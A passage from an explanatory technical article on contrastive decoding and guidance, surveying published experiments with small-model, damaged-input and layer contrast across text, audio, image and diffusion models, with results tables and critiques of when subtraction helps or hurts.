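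They also tried a smaller model as the weak one, fine-tuning Qwen2-1.5B on the same data and subtracting its scores from those of the extrapolated 7-billion-parameter version. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points in law and 1.2 in logic but fell by 7.7 in mathematics. In two of the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from about 57% to about 16%. If the average covers ten runs, as in the main experiments, those two drops account for the entire loss. Evidently, a pair of models that works well in most runs can fail badly in others that differ only in the random seed.

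The best contrast strength, β, varied as well. On the logic questions, raising β to 0.8 took the extrapolated Llama model from 55.1% to 57.3%. The extrapolated Deepseek model gained only 0.1 points at its best setting, β = 0.2, and lost half a point at β = 1.0. Tao and colleagues picked β using questions with known answers.

### Building the errors in on purpose

A cleaner test is to give two copies of one model errors of a known kind. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) did this with image generators in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it over many steps to make a picture. At each step, a neural network predicts the clean picture. In their method, *autoguidance*, a weaker network makes the same prediction. The generator subtracts the weak prediction from the strong one, multiplies the difference by β, and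 adds the result to the strong prediction. (They write the setting as w = 1 + β.) They expected a weaker version of a model to make broadly the same errors as the stronger one, but larger.

The experiment started with a well-trained model with an FID of 2.56. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Randomly switching off 5% of the internal signals (dropout) in one copy of the model raised the FID to 4.98, and switching off 10% in another raised it to 15.00. Guiding the first copy with the second brought the FID down to 2.55, as good as the undamaged model. Raising the noise level of the input images by 10% in one copy and 20% in another gave FIDs of 3.96 and 9.73, and guidance brought the result to 2.56. But when one copy had dropout and the other had extra noise, guidance gave no improvement at any strength.

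The best settings fit the formula well. If doubling the extra noise doubles the resulting error, m is 2 and the shared error should vanish at β = 1/(m − 1) = 1. The best β was exactly 1 for noise and 1.25 for dropout, where the weak copy also had twice the corruption.

Networks with these artificial faults weren't useful as weak models for the undamaged network, presumably because it didn't have those faults. A smaller network with a sixteenth of the training did work, improving the FID from 2.56 to 1.34. Most of the benefit came from the shorter training. A weak network that differed only in training time gave 1.51, and one that differed only in size gave 2.13.

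In *In-situ Autoguidance*, Gu and Hou (2025) argued that switching on dropout in the main network would produce an ideal weak predictor, because the two would share every parameter. With this predictor, the FID was 2.57, no better than without guidance, and a second measure of image quality worsened from 68.6 to 90.1. Evidently, two predictors can share all their parameters and still make different errors.

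An early checkpoint from the strong model's own training run is more likely to share its errors. *SWIFT* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a related method that applies the contrast during training, by moving the strong model's training targets away from the weak model's predictions. In the paper's mathematical model of training, the weak model has learned less of every pattern than the strong one, so its errors point in the same direction and are larger. A small enough contrast then always brings the strong model closer to the ideal prediction than ordinary training of the same length, but a larger one can overshoot. However, the proof assumes unlimited data and identical starting points, which rules out errors peculiar to one model.

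Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, doubt that guidance improves pictures by cancelling errors. They measured the prediction error in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the weak predictor is the same network without the text prompt. The developers' recommended guidance strength increased the error at every step, by up to four times, even though the pictures got better. For most of the models they tested, the β that minimised the error was zero or negative. They also found that, with two separate image models, pushing either one's predictions away from the other's improved the FID. Error cancellation is hard to reconcile with this result, because it requires the subtracted model to make the larger shared errors, which can't be true of both models.

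Another proposed mechanism is that guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions enough to restore lost variation. The variation is lost because the network is trained to predict, at each step, the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noise, and averages vary less than real pictures do. A rule based on this idea recommends a guidance scale of 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, close to the published value of 7.5, which people had chosen by hand.

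This mechanism probably doesn't apply to text in the same form, because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token instead of an average of the tokens. But the measurements show that contrast can make outputs look better while making the underlying predictions less accurate. Better-looking output is therefore weak evidence that contrast has removed errors.

### Contrast as an imitation of a larger model

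Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, explain contrast in terms of model size instead of error. Suppose that, within a model family, the logit of each token rises or falls in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. The strong and weak models give two points on that line, and adding β times the difference between them extends it to a larger model that nobody has built. If the strong model has S parameters and the weak one W, the size H of the imitated model follows from

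log H = log S + β(log S − log W), so H = S × (S/W)^β

For the 65-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter LLaMA models at β = 0.5, S/W is about 43 and its square root about 6.6, so H is about 430 billion. (Chang and colleagues write the contrast strength as a temperature T, with 1/T = β/(1 + β), which makes T = 3 in this case.)

The theorem would explain why contrastive decoding often works better with a very small weak model, since a wider gap between the two models extends the line further. It also gives a reason to choose both models from the same family, because if they learned from different data, the line would partly reflect that difference. For example, if the weak model mentioned one politician more often than the strong model did, the combined output would tilt towards that politician's rival.

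The explanation is less accurate the more the lines curve. When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA is the weak model and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA is the strong one, the formula predicts that the combination will imitate a model with about 200 billion parameters, which should beat the strong model alone. In O'Brien and Lewis's experiments on school mathematics, the combination did slightly worse than the strong model alone.

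One reason for such failures is that a straight line never levels off. Chang and colleagues describe a question whose clues point to bees. Even a tiny model gives "Bees" a high probability, so a larger model has little room to raise it. The tiny model gives the rarer word "Invertebrates" a very low score, while the larger model scores it as a possible answer. The logit of "Invertebrates" thus rises steeply with size, and extending the line puts it ahead of "Bees", although many invertebrates don't fit the clues because they can't fly. Chang and colleagues call this *obvious blindness*. In terms of the error formula, the tiny model's low score for "Invertebrates" is itself an error, and −βv turns it into a bonus for that answer. The earlier "unicorn" example is an extreme case of the same problem.

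The remedy that Chang and colleagues propose, *asymptotic probability decoding*, replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off. It works as follows:

1. Run several models from one family on a sample of text, and record the probabilities that each gives to the likeliest next tokens.
2. For each token, fit an exponential curve to show how its probability changes with model size and what value it approaches as size increases without limit.
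3. Fine-tune the smallest model so that subtracting its logits from the strong model's gives probabilities close to those limiting values.
4. Generate text by ordinary contrastive decoding, with the fine-tuned small model as the weak one.

The second and third steps happen in a single round of training on about a million lines of Wikipedia. Generation then takes the same amount of compute as ordinary contrastive decoding. However, the limiting value is only an estimate of what an enormous model trained on similar text would output. If larger models in the family assign a higher probability to a falsehood than smaller ones do, the curve will approach a high probability for it.

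Chang and colleagues tested both methods with Pythia, a family of open models, using the 6.9-billion-parameter model as the strong one and the 70-million-parameter model as the weak one. The table shows accuracy on common-sense and science questions, with the 12-billion-parameter model for comparison.

| Test | 6.9B alone | Contrastive decoding | Asymptotic decoding | 12B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
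| CommonsenseQA | 65.8% | 67.1% | 68.5% | 66.0% |
| QASC, relevant facts supplied | 85.6% | 86.2% | 87.4% | 84.5% |
| QASC, question only | 62.1% | 63.3% | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| ARC | 69.2% | 69.9% | 69.8% | 71.9% |
| SocialIQA | 66.2% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

The two QASC rows support the diagnosis of obvious blindness. The curve does better than the straight line when the question comes with the relevant facts, which make the answer obvious, and about equally well when it doesn't. The test favoured both methods, though, because Chang and colleagues used the best contrast strength for each task and kept only questions whose right answer was among the strong model's 20 most likely tokens.

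Results with other model families were less consistent. With Meta's OPT models, ordinary contrastive decoding did better than asymptotic decoding on CommonsenseQA (70.7% against 69.5%) and SocialIQA (71.2% against 69.0%). In open-ended writing with OPT, asymptotic decoding reduced the share of named people, places and other entities that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages from 36.0% to 32.3%, but the share of severely repetitive passages rose from 2.5% to 5.2%.

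## What subtraction gains and loses across tasks

According to the algebra, subtraction should help where the weak model makes the same mistakes as the strong one, but worse. Repetition is one such mistake, because small models repeat themselves more than large ones. Contrastive decoding was first tested on open-ended writing, where repetition is common. Results from later tests, on questions with right answers, are far less consistent.

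### Open-ended text

Li and colleagues gave models the first 32 words of a news article, Wikipedia page or book and had them write the next 256 tokens. The strong models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two larger OPT models. In all three domains, contrastive decoding had the highest MAUVE score and its text stayed closest in meaning to the prompt. Its wording was slightly less varied than randomly sampled text but much more varied than greedily decoded text. Human raters judging coherence chose it 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the most probable tokens.

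Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, disputed MAUVE as a metric. They compared contrastive decoding with *contrastive search*, a method that Su had helped to develop and that uses only one model. Among the few most probable tokens, contrastive search favours those whose internal representation is least like that of the tokens already written. Su and Xu generated passages with GPT-2 XL from the same prompts as before, and asked four native speakers which of two passages a human was more likely to have written.

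| Domain | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | Raters preferred decoding | Raters preferred search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.2 | 84.1 | 29.5% | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 | 78.0 | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| Stories | 93.2 | 84.7 | 32.0% | 67.0% |

MAUVE and the raters ranked the two methods in opposite orders every time. Su and Xu recommended judging text by both its variety and its coherence, which they measured as the text's average log-probability under a third model. Neither measure is enough alone, since greedy decoding scored best on coherence even though its output was full of repeated phrases.

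The human judgments are the better evidence, although they come from only 150 prompts. They suggest that readers prefer contrastive decoding to random sampling, but like it less than a method with no weak model. Some repetition also remained after the subtraction. In a sample news story about drone strikes, three sentences in a row began "The drones would".

### Written reasoning improves and recall suffers

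O'Brien and Lewis tested subtraction on questions with right answers. Their strong models were Meta's original LLaMA models without fine-tuning, and their usual weak model was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. The prompts contained eight worked examples to get the models to write out their reasoning before answering. This table shows accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

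| Strong model | No contrast | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.7% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| 13 billion | 17.0% | 21.0% | 22.9% | 20.4% |
| 30 billion | 35.2% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| 65 billion | 51.0% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 44.6% |

Every model improved at β = 0.5, but at β = 1 the largest did worse than with no contrast. The largest model did best at β = 0.25 and the others at 0.5. The largest may need a smaller β because, under the error formula, a wider gap between the models requires a smaller β to cancel their shared errors. The gains also depended on the weak model used. Subtracting the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model slightly lowered the largest model's score.

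In 2023, a 65-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on this test, just ahead of GPT-3.5. Current models solve nearly all of these problems, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence about which mistakes subtraction removes.

On other sets of word problems, contrast raised the largest LLaMA's score by 4.7 points (ASDiv) and 3.6 points (AQuA) but lowered it by 1.3 (SVAMP). On MATH, a much harder set, the model solved 10.6% of problems without contrast and 10.3% with it. O'Brien and Lewis suspect that contrast can't help with tasks well beyond the strong model's ability, which is consistent with the point that reweighting the scores can't supply an answer the model lacks.

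Subtraction still helped when the final answer was chosen by majority vote over 20 sampled solutions to each GSM8K problem, raising accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%. Voting removes most accidental slips, so the further gain suggests that subtraction corrects some mistakes the model makes consistently.

O'Brien and Lewis classified the mistakes in 100 GSM8K problems by hand. With contrast, the share of problems with a missing step fell from 22% to 20%, and misunderstandings of the question fell from 24% to 21%. But arithmetic errors rose from 4% to 8%, so total errors fell only from 54% to 52%. Changes of two to four problems could easily be chance, but a separate test gives some support to the arithmetic result. On bare multiplications and subtractions, the largest model's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.6%, and none of the smaller models improved.

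Contrast also made the models copy less of the question into their solutions. Copying adds nothing to an argument, and a small model might well do it more. When the worked examples in the prompt gave only final answers, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and contrast brought no consistent gain. Contrast seems to help models choose the next step of an argument rather than produce an answer outright.

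Factual recall got worse. The largest model's score fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about elementary science. The TriviaQA answer key is incomplete, and when O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 answers marked wrong from each method, about half were right. Correcting for this raised both methods' scores but left the gap at about two points.

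This result is awkward for elicitation, because one of the original reasons for using contrast was that large models know facts that small ones never learned. One explanation is that trivia questions often have well-known answers, to which a small model also gives fairly high probability. Subtraction would then penalise the right answer and favour rarer names, as in obvious blindness. O'Brien and Lewis didn't test this explanation. They also reused the settings from the reasoning tasks, so a smaller β might have done less damage.

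Common-sense questions gave mixed results. The 30-billion-parameter model lost 3.6 points on CommonsenseQA, and the largest lost 0.4 there but gained 2.0 on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of inference. (The Pythia models that Chang and colleagues tested did gain on CommonsenseQA, but with the best contrast strength for each task.)

O'Brien and Lewis also used contrast to rank given answers rather than generate new ones. The biggest gain was on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most sensible ending to an everyday scene. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 87.4% at β = 0.5 and to 88.0% at β = 1. Ranking by probability alone favours endings made of predictable phrases, and subtracting the small model's scores removes some of that advantage. Accuracy on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, barely changed (63.5% to 63.4%).

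### Contrast as a source of training text

A similar split between reasoning and simpler skills appears when researchers use contrastive decoding to generate training text. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* trained new models on a mixture of 70% original and 30% generated text. Contrastive text helped most with tracking objects through a passage, such as items moved between boxes. Accuracy on this task was 30.4%, against 28.1% with ordinary sampled text and 27.8% with no generated text. Ordinary sampled text was slightly better for grammar (72.1% against 71.7%) and for predicting unseen text. That fits the earlier warning that subtraction also penalises correct grammar.

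In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated answers to about 250,000 user requests by subtracting a model's scores before fine-tuning from its scores afterwards, then trained other models on those answers. Across nine pairs of teacher and student, the students averaged 48.9 on WildBench, a test of realistic requests, compared with 45.3 for students trained on the teachers' ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, a smaller test, those trained on the contrastive answers scored higher in only five of the nine pairs.

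A language model rated the contrastive answers themselves no better than ordinary ones. Ichinose and colleagues infer that contrast isolates the skill of following instructions, which the students then learn more easily. But language models also graded the students, and the tests measured helpfulness, so the results provide little evidence about whether the students' factual claims were right.

### One model with and without its input

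Another way to get a weak predictor is to run the strong model a second time on a damaged input. The rule is the same as before, except that both sets of logits come from one model:

score(i) = (1 + β) z(i | input) − β z(i | damaged input)

Here z(i | input) is the logit of token i when the model has the full input. The difference between the two predictors is meant to reflect what the input contributes, whereas in earlier examples it reflected what a larger model had learned.

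Suppose a model describes a photograph of a kitchen and mentions a fridge that isn't there, because kitchens in its training data usually had one. If we blur the photograph, the model should rely even more on that association. Subtracting the scores for the blurred version from the scores for the original should then remove the fridge and leave what the model got from the image. *Visual contrastive decoding* uses this approach, adding random noise to the image. Other methods put a misleading instruction in the prompt, or hide all but the least informative parts of the image. For audio, researchers add noise to the recording or leave the recording out.

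*Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Monti and colleagues, 2024) applies subtraction to question answering with retrieved documents, using irrelevant passages as the damaged input. A model given an irrelevant passage has to answer mostly from memory, so subtracting its scores favours answers that depend on the relevant passage. Zhao and colleagues report that this answers questions better than earlier methods.

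Subtracting a model's stored knowledge to make it rely more on a supplied document is almost the opposite of eliciting what the model knows. It helps when the document is right and the model's memory is out of date, but it favours the error when the document is wrong and the memory is right.

### Which errors contrast corrects in audio models

Accuracy alone doesn't show which mistakes a method corrects. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined which mistakes such methods correct in three models that answer questions about recordings. They used a contrast strength of 1 for the methods that damage the audio, and compared each with greedy decoding.

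Removing the audio for the weak predictor gave very different results across models. Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 69.6% to 82.7% on SAKURA, which tests recognition of animals, emotions, speakers' gender and languages. It also rose from 45.1% to 54.3% on MMAR, which tests harder reasoning about mixed sounds. DeSTA2.5-Audio gained 1.1 points on SAKURA and lost 2.9 on a third test, MMAU. Audio Flamingo 3 gained 2.6 points on SAKURA and lost 1.1 on MMAU.

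To explain the difference, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers into four types. Six people also labelled 300 responses, and on Qwen's answers GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The table shows how often contrast corrected each type of error in Qwen, and the average probability the weak predictor gave to the first word of the original wrong answer.

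| Type of error | Corrected | Weak predictor's probability for the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Claims there is no audio | 41.2% | 0.66 |
| Guesses or refuses to answer | 34.2% | 0.61 |
| Gives specific but flawed reasons | 22.8% | 0.40 |
| Asserts a wrong answer without reasons | 19.1% | 0.16 |

(The correction rates average two methods, removing the audio and adding noise to it. The probabilities are for removal only.)

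Without a recording, Qwen tends to begin with hesitant words such as "Hmm" or "Sorry". Subtracting the scores it gives without a recording makes those openings less likely, which often prevents the model from saying that it can't hear anything. Among answers with that error, subtraction corrected 56.0% when it changed the first word and 10.5% when it didn't. Among answers with flawed reasoning, changing the first word made almost no difference (23.6% against 22.6%). The mistake in those answers comes later, and the weak predictor doesn't make a stronger version of it.

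About two-thirds of Qwen's errors were guesses or false claims that the audio was silent. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, 80.5% of errors were flawed reasoning, and in Audio Flamingo 3, 99.5% were bare assertions. Contrast corrected 17.6% of Audio Flamingo 3's bare assertions but made 6.2% of its correct answers wrong. The model was right about 72% of the time across the six tasks, so it gained roughly 5 points from corrections and lost roughly 4.5 from new mistakes. Some of the corrections are probably luck, because changing a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test sometimes gives the right one by chance.

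Lin and colleagues recommend checking what kinds of errors a model makes on a small sample before using contrast. Their findings are discouraging for a supervisor who knows less than the model, because contrast corrects confident wrong answers least often. Those errors are much harder to spot than a refusal or a claim that there was no recording, which anyone can see.

### Side effects that look like better vision

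In image models, gains in accuracy may be unrelated to the errors that contrast is supposed to correct. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) re-examined three popular methods using POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present in a picture. The right answer is "Yes" for half of the questions. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model on two of the test's subsets.

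| Method | COCO random: accuracy | Answered "Yes" | GQA adversarial: accuracy | Answered "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Noisy image only | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

The noise made the model answer "No" more often, although it was meant to make the model report objects that weren't there. Subtracting the scores produced with noise therefore pushed the answers towards "Yes". That helped on the first subset, where the model had been answering "No" too often, and hurt on the second, where it was already answering "Yes" too often.

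Yin and colleagues then tried two sham treatments that couldn't improve the model's vision. One changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the two options had nearly equal probabilities, and the other added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. On the first subset, the two treatments scored 89.6% and 87.6%, compared with 88.6% for visual contrastive decoding.

When a model samples its answers, the plausibility mask can improve accuracy without any subtraction. Asked about a mobile phone that wasn't in the picture, LLaVA gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling would give the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The mask removes "Yes" because it is less than a tenth as likely as "No", so the model always answers this question correctly. On the GQA questions, the mask alone gave LLaVA nearly the same accuracy as the full method in two of the three subsets. In the easiest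 subset, the full method was 1.2 points better.

LLaVA mentioned an absent object in 25.4% of its captions with visual contrastive decoding, compared with 21.6% with greedy decoding.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) extends the critique to newer models and examines LLaVA's internal layers. A simple probe could detect from the early layers whether the object was present, almost as well with a damaged input as with the original. Both predictions therefore contained the useful information, so subtraction largely cancelled it. When LLaVA wrongly answered "Yes", visual contrastive decoding pushed it further towards "Yes" 96.5% of the time. Adding one well-chosen constant to every question's score gave 86.9% accuracy, better than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrast methods.

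The same work tested captions from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With LLaVA, 57.4% of sampled captions mentioned an absent object. The rate was 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding, 53.4% with the mask alone and 50.0% with greedy decoding, which was also best for the other two models. Replacing LLaVA's contrast scores with random numbers of similar size gave a rate of 51.4%, so the real scores did worse than noise. These rates are higher than Yin and colleagues' because the captions came from a different sample and setup.

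This later work supports the critique, but the critique doesn't carry over fully to other tasks. O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding for their main GSM8K results. Greedy decoding picks the top token, which always survives the mask, so the mask alone changes nothing and the gain must come from the subtraction. Lin and colleagues also compared against greedy decoding, and their method of removing the audio used no mask.

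A uniform shift could still explain much of the audio result. A fixed penalty on "Hmm" and "Sorry" might help Qwen as much as running it a second time without the recording. Testing this would take little compute, and it is the audio equivalent of adding a constant to every yes-or-no question.

### Current reasoning models, and contrast only where they are unsure

Most of the evidence for contrast with a separate small model comes from base models released in 2023 or earlier. O'Brien and Lewis tried one fine-tuned pair, FLAN-T5 models with 11 billion and 80 million parameters, and accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 16.4% to 17.4%. They left open whether contrast would help larger fine-tuned models. Few tests of small-model contrast have used current reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer. Newer work on such models, including *DoubtLess* (2026), which aims at more efficient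 reasoning, tends to focus on using contrast without further training.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, make the weak predictor from the reasoning model itself and apply contrast only where the model is unsure. Their method works as follows:

1. At each step, take the model's most probable tokens and average their negative log-probabilities. The average is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the others are then very improbable, so a high value means confidence.
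2. Compare this value with those of recent tokens.
3. Keep a second copy of the text in which a meaningless placeholder replaces the tokens the model was most confident about.
4. When confidence is unusually low, subtract the scores based on the second copy. Otherwise, decode as usual.

They tested Qwen3 models on four student math competitions, averaging accuracy over eight attempts at each problem. Each cell gives accuracy without contrast, then with it.

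| Competition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 77.1% | 73.8% → 78.8% | 79.6% → 81.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.8% → 67.9% | 67.9% → 71.7% | 68.8% → 73.8% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 61.7% → 65.0% | 69.6% → 72.5% | 72.8% → 75.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 42.9% → 46.3% | 44.6% → 47.9% | 49.2% → 50.8% |

The gains are consistent, and the AIME solutions also became shorter. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a four-point gain means little more than one more problem solved per attempt. Tang and colleagues chose their thresholds using AIME 2025 and kept them for the other competitions, so the other three rows are the fairer test.

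It is also unclear how much the contrast itself contributes. The placeholders flatten the second prediction, spreading its probability over more tokens. If it were completely flat, the subtraction would multiply the strong model's logits by 1 + β. This would make the most likely tokens even more likely, as lowering the sampling temperature does. The main comparison was with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Lowering the temperature only at the same uncertain tokens would show whether that works as well with less compute.

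Another method that acts only at uncertain tokens, *minimal test-time intervention*, compares the model's predictions with those it makes under a discouraging instruction. When Tang and colleagues tested it on HMMT, it beat their own method for Qwen3-8B (53.3%) but lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 40.0%. Lin and colleagues adapted it to audio by telling the model to ignore the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni then gained 7.0 points on SAKURA but lost 3.2 on MMAU and 5.3 on MMAR. Acting only when the model is unsure doesn't guarantee a gain, and by design it leaves confident errors uncorrected, as the plausibility mask often does.

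### When the larger model is the worse one

Contrasting models of different sizes assumes that the larger one is usually closer to the truth. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, tests for exceptions with 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as one about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. In the first results, the largest models were generally the least truthful. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. A larger model learns its training text better, including the false things people often write.

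Subtraction should magnify this kind of falsehood, because the strong model is more likely to make the mistake than the weak one. This is a prediction for small-model contrast, since O'Brien and Lewis didn't test it on TruthfulQA. Layer contrast raises scores on TruthfulQA, but its weak predictor is not a smaller model.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022, collected eleven more tasks on which larger models did worse. In one, models had to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to recite the usual version. Google researchers later tested a model with 540 billion parameters and found that only four of the eleven tasks still showed a steady decline. On six others, accuracy fell as models grew and then rose again.

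Because of such reversals, the effect of contrast depends on which two models we choose. If both are on the falling part of the curve, subtraction extends the decline, even though a much larger model would do better. If the weak model is near the lowest point and the strong one is past it, subtraction should help. Someone who can't check the answers can't tell from the two models' scores which case applies.

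These tests are now less useful as examples of large models failing. Fine-tuned assistants do much better on TruthfulQA than the base models of 2021 did. Its questions and answers have also been online for years, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. The problem could still arise wherever training text repeats a mistake that no public test covers.

### Results by task and type of error

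The table gives the main results. "Small model" means a separate weak model, and "damaged input" means a second run of the same model.

| Task | Weak predictor | Gain or loss | Errors involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing, GPT-2 XL | Small model | Raters prefer it to random sampling but not to contrastive search | Repetition and drifting off topic, which are worse in small models |
| School mathematics with written steps, LLaMA-65B | Small model | 51.0% → 56.8% at β = 0.5; 44.6% at β = 1 | Slightly fewer missing steps and misunderstandings, more arithmetic errors |
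| Bare arithmetic, LLaMA-65B | Small model | 58.4% → 57.6% | Miscalculation |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag), LLaMA-65B | Small model | 84.2% → 88.0% at β = 1 | Probably a preference for predictable phrases |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA), LLaMA-65B | Small model | 72.2% → 69.9% | Failed recall; possibly a penalty on well-known right answers |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 | Damaged input, at uncertain tokens only | Gains of 1.7 to 5.0 points | Choices about which the model is unsure |
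| Audio recognition (SAKURA), Qwen2.5-Omni | Damaged input | 69.6% → 82.7% | False claims that there is no audio, and guesses |
| Audio reasoning (MMAU), Audio Flamingo 3 | Damaged input | 75.0% → 73.9% | Confident wrong assertions |
| Yes-or-no questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 | Damaged input | 87.1% → 88.6% on one subset; 80.9% → 78.0% on another | A general tendency to say "No" or "Yes", not false perception |
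| Image captions, LLaVA-1.5 | Damaged input | Captions with an absent object: 21.6% → 25.4% | False perception, which got worse |
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Small model | Predicted loss where larger models are less truthful | Falsehoods that the strong model has learned better |

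## Contrasting early layers with the final one

Layer contrast takes the weak predictor from the strong model's own early layers, so it doesn't need a second model with the same vocabulary, as small-model contrast does, or a second run, as damaged-input contrast does. A model builds each prediction layer by layer. If it brings in facts mostly in the later layers, subtracting an early layer's prediction from the final one should keep the facts and remove the guesswork.

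### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A language model is a stack of *layers*, between 16 and 80 in most of the models below. For each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*, and every layer updates it by adding to each number. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed grid of numbers, the *unembedding matrix*, to get a logit for each token in its vocabulary.

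nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied that last step to GPT-2's middle layers. This gives a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped there. Researchers call the technique the *logit lens*, and they call stopping at a middle layer *early exit*. The readings make sense because each layer only adds to the hidden state it receives, so the format of the information tends to stay the same throughout. In a 48-layer GPT-2, the earliest readings were sometimes nonsense. Later ones were words of the right general kind, and then better guesses. But the last layers don't always settle on the right word. After "model with 175", an earlier layer favoured "million" and the final output was a comma, while the real text continued with "billion".

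The logit lens is less reliable on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a passage where the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. The paper's remedy, the *tuned lens*, trains a small translation step for each layer to bring that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. With the tuned lens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), facts often show up much earlier than with the logit lens. A fact that seems to appear late may have been there earlier in a form that the logit lens can't read.

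### How DoLa works

The best-known version of layer contrast is *DoLa*, or "decoding by contrasting layers" (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). In its example, the model must name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a high probability in every layer, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises in the upper layers. Suppose Seattle has a probability of 0.5 in both an early layer and the last one, and Olympia goes from 0.1 to 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The ratio of final to early probability is 1 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia, so contrast picks Olympia.

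Before using the method, one divides the layers into two to four blocks and picks the block that does best on questions with known answers. The even-numbered layers in that block are the candidates. Each new token then takes five steps:

1. Run the model once, keeping the hidden state from every candidate layer.
2. Use the unembedding matrix to read a probability distribution from each one.
3. Measure how far each distribution is from the final one, and choose the layer that differs most.
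4. Apply the plausibility mask with α = 0.1. Score each remaining token by its final log-probability minus its log-probability in the chosen layer.
5. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. When generating text, also penalise tokens that have already appeared, because DoLa otherwise tends to repeat itself in long solutions.

The distance in step 3 is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

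JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σᵢ Q(i) log(Q(i)/M(i))

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the distributions match, and reaches its maximum of log 2 when no token has positive probability in both. Chuang and colleagues choose the layer that differs most from the final one because the model must have changed its prediction a lot after that layer, perhaps by adding facts. Step 4 is the plain log-ratio that Li and colleagues used for small-model contrast, with no β to moderate it. In the original tests, DoLa increased decoding time by only 1 to 8%.

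### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the first LLaMA models and compared it with small-model contrast, which used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the weak model. In the table, "best answer" is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model scores the best true option above all the false ones. The next two columns come from the version of the test in which models write their own answers.

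| Strong model | Decoding | Best answer | Truthful and informative | "I have no comment" | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | Ordinary | 28.3% | 32.4% | 6.7% | 66.6% | 16.7% |
| | Small-model contrast | 24.4% | 44.4% | 20.3% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
| | DoLa | 28.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% | 67.6% | 18.0% |
| 33 billion | Ordinary | 31.7% | 31.7% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 33.8% |
| | Small-model contrast | 33.0% | 36.7% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 28.4% |
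| | DoLa | 30.5% | 49.1% | 8.2% | 72.1% | 35.5% |
| 65 billion | Ordinary | 30.8% | 34.8% | 19.1% | 70.5% | 51.2% |
| | Small-model contrast | 29.3% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.5% | 44.0% |
| | DoLa | 31.1% | 49.2% | 4.8% | 72.9% | 54.0% |

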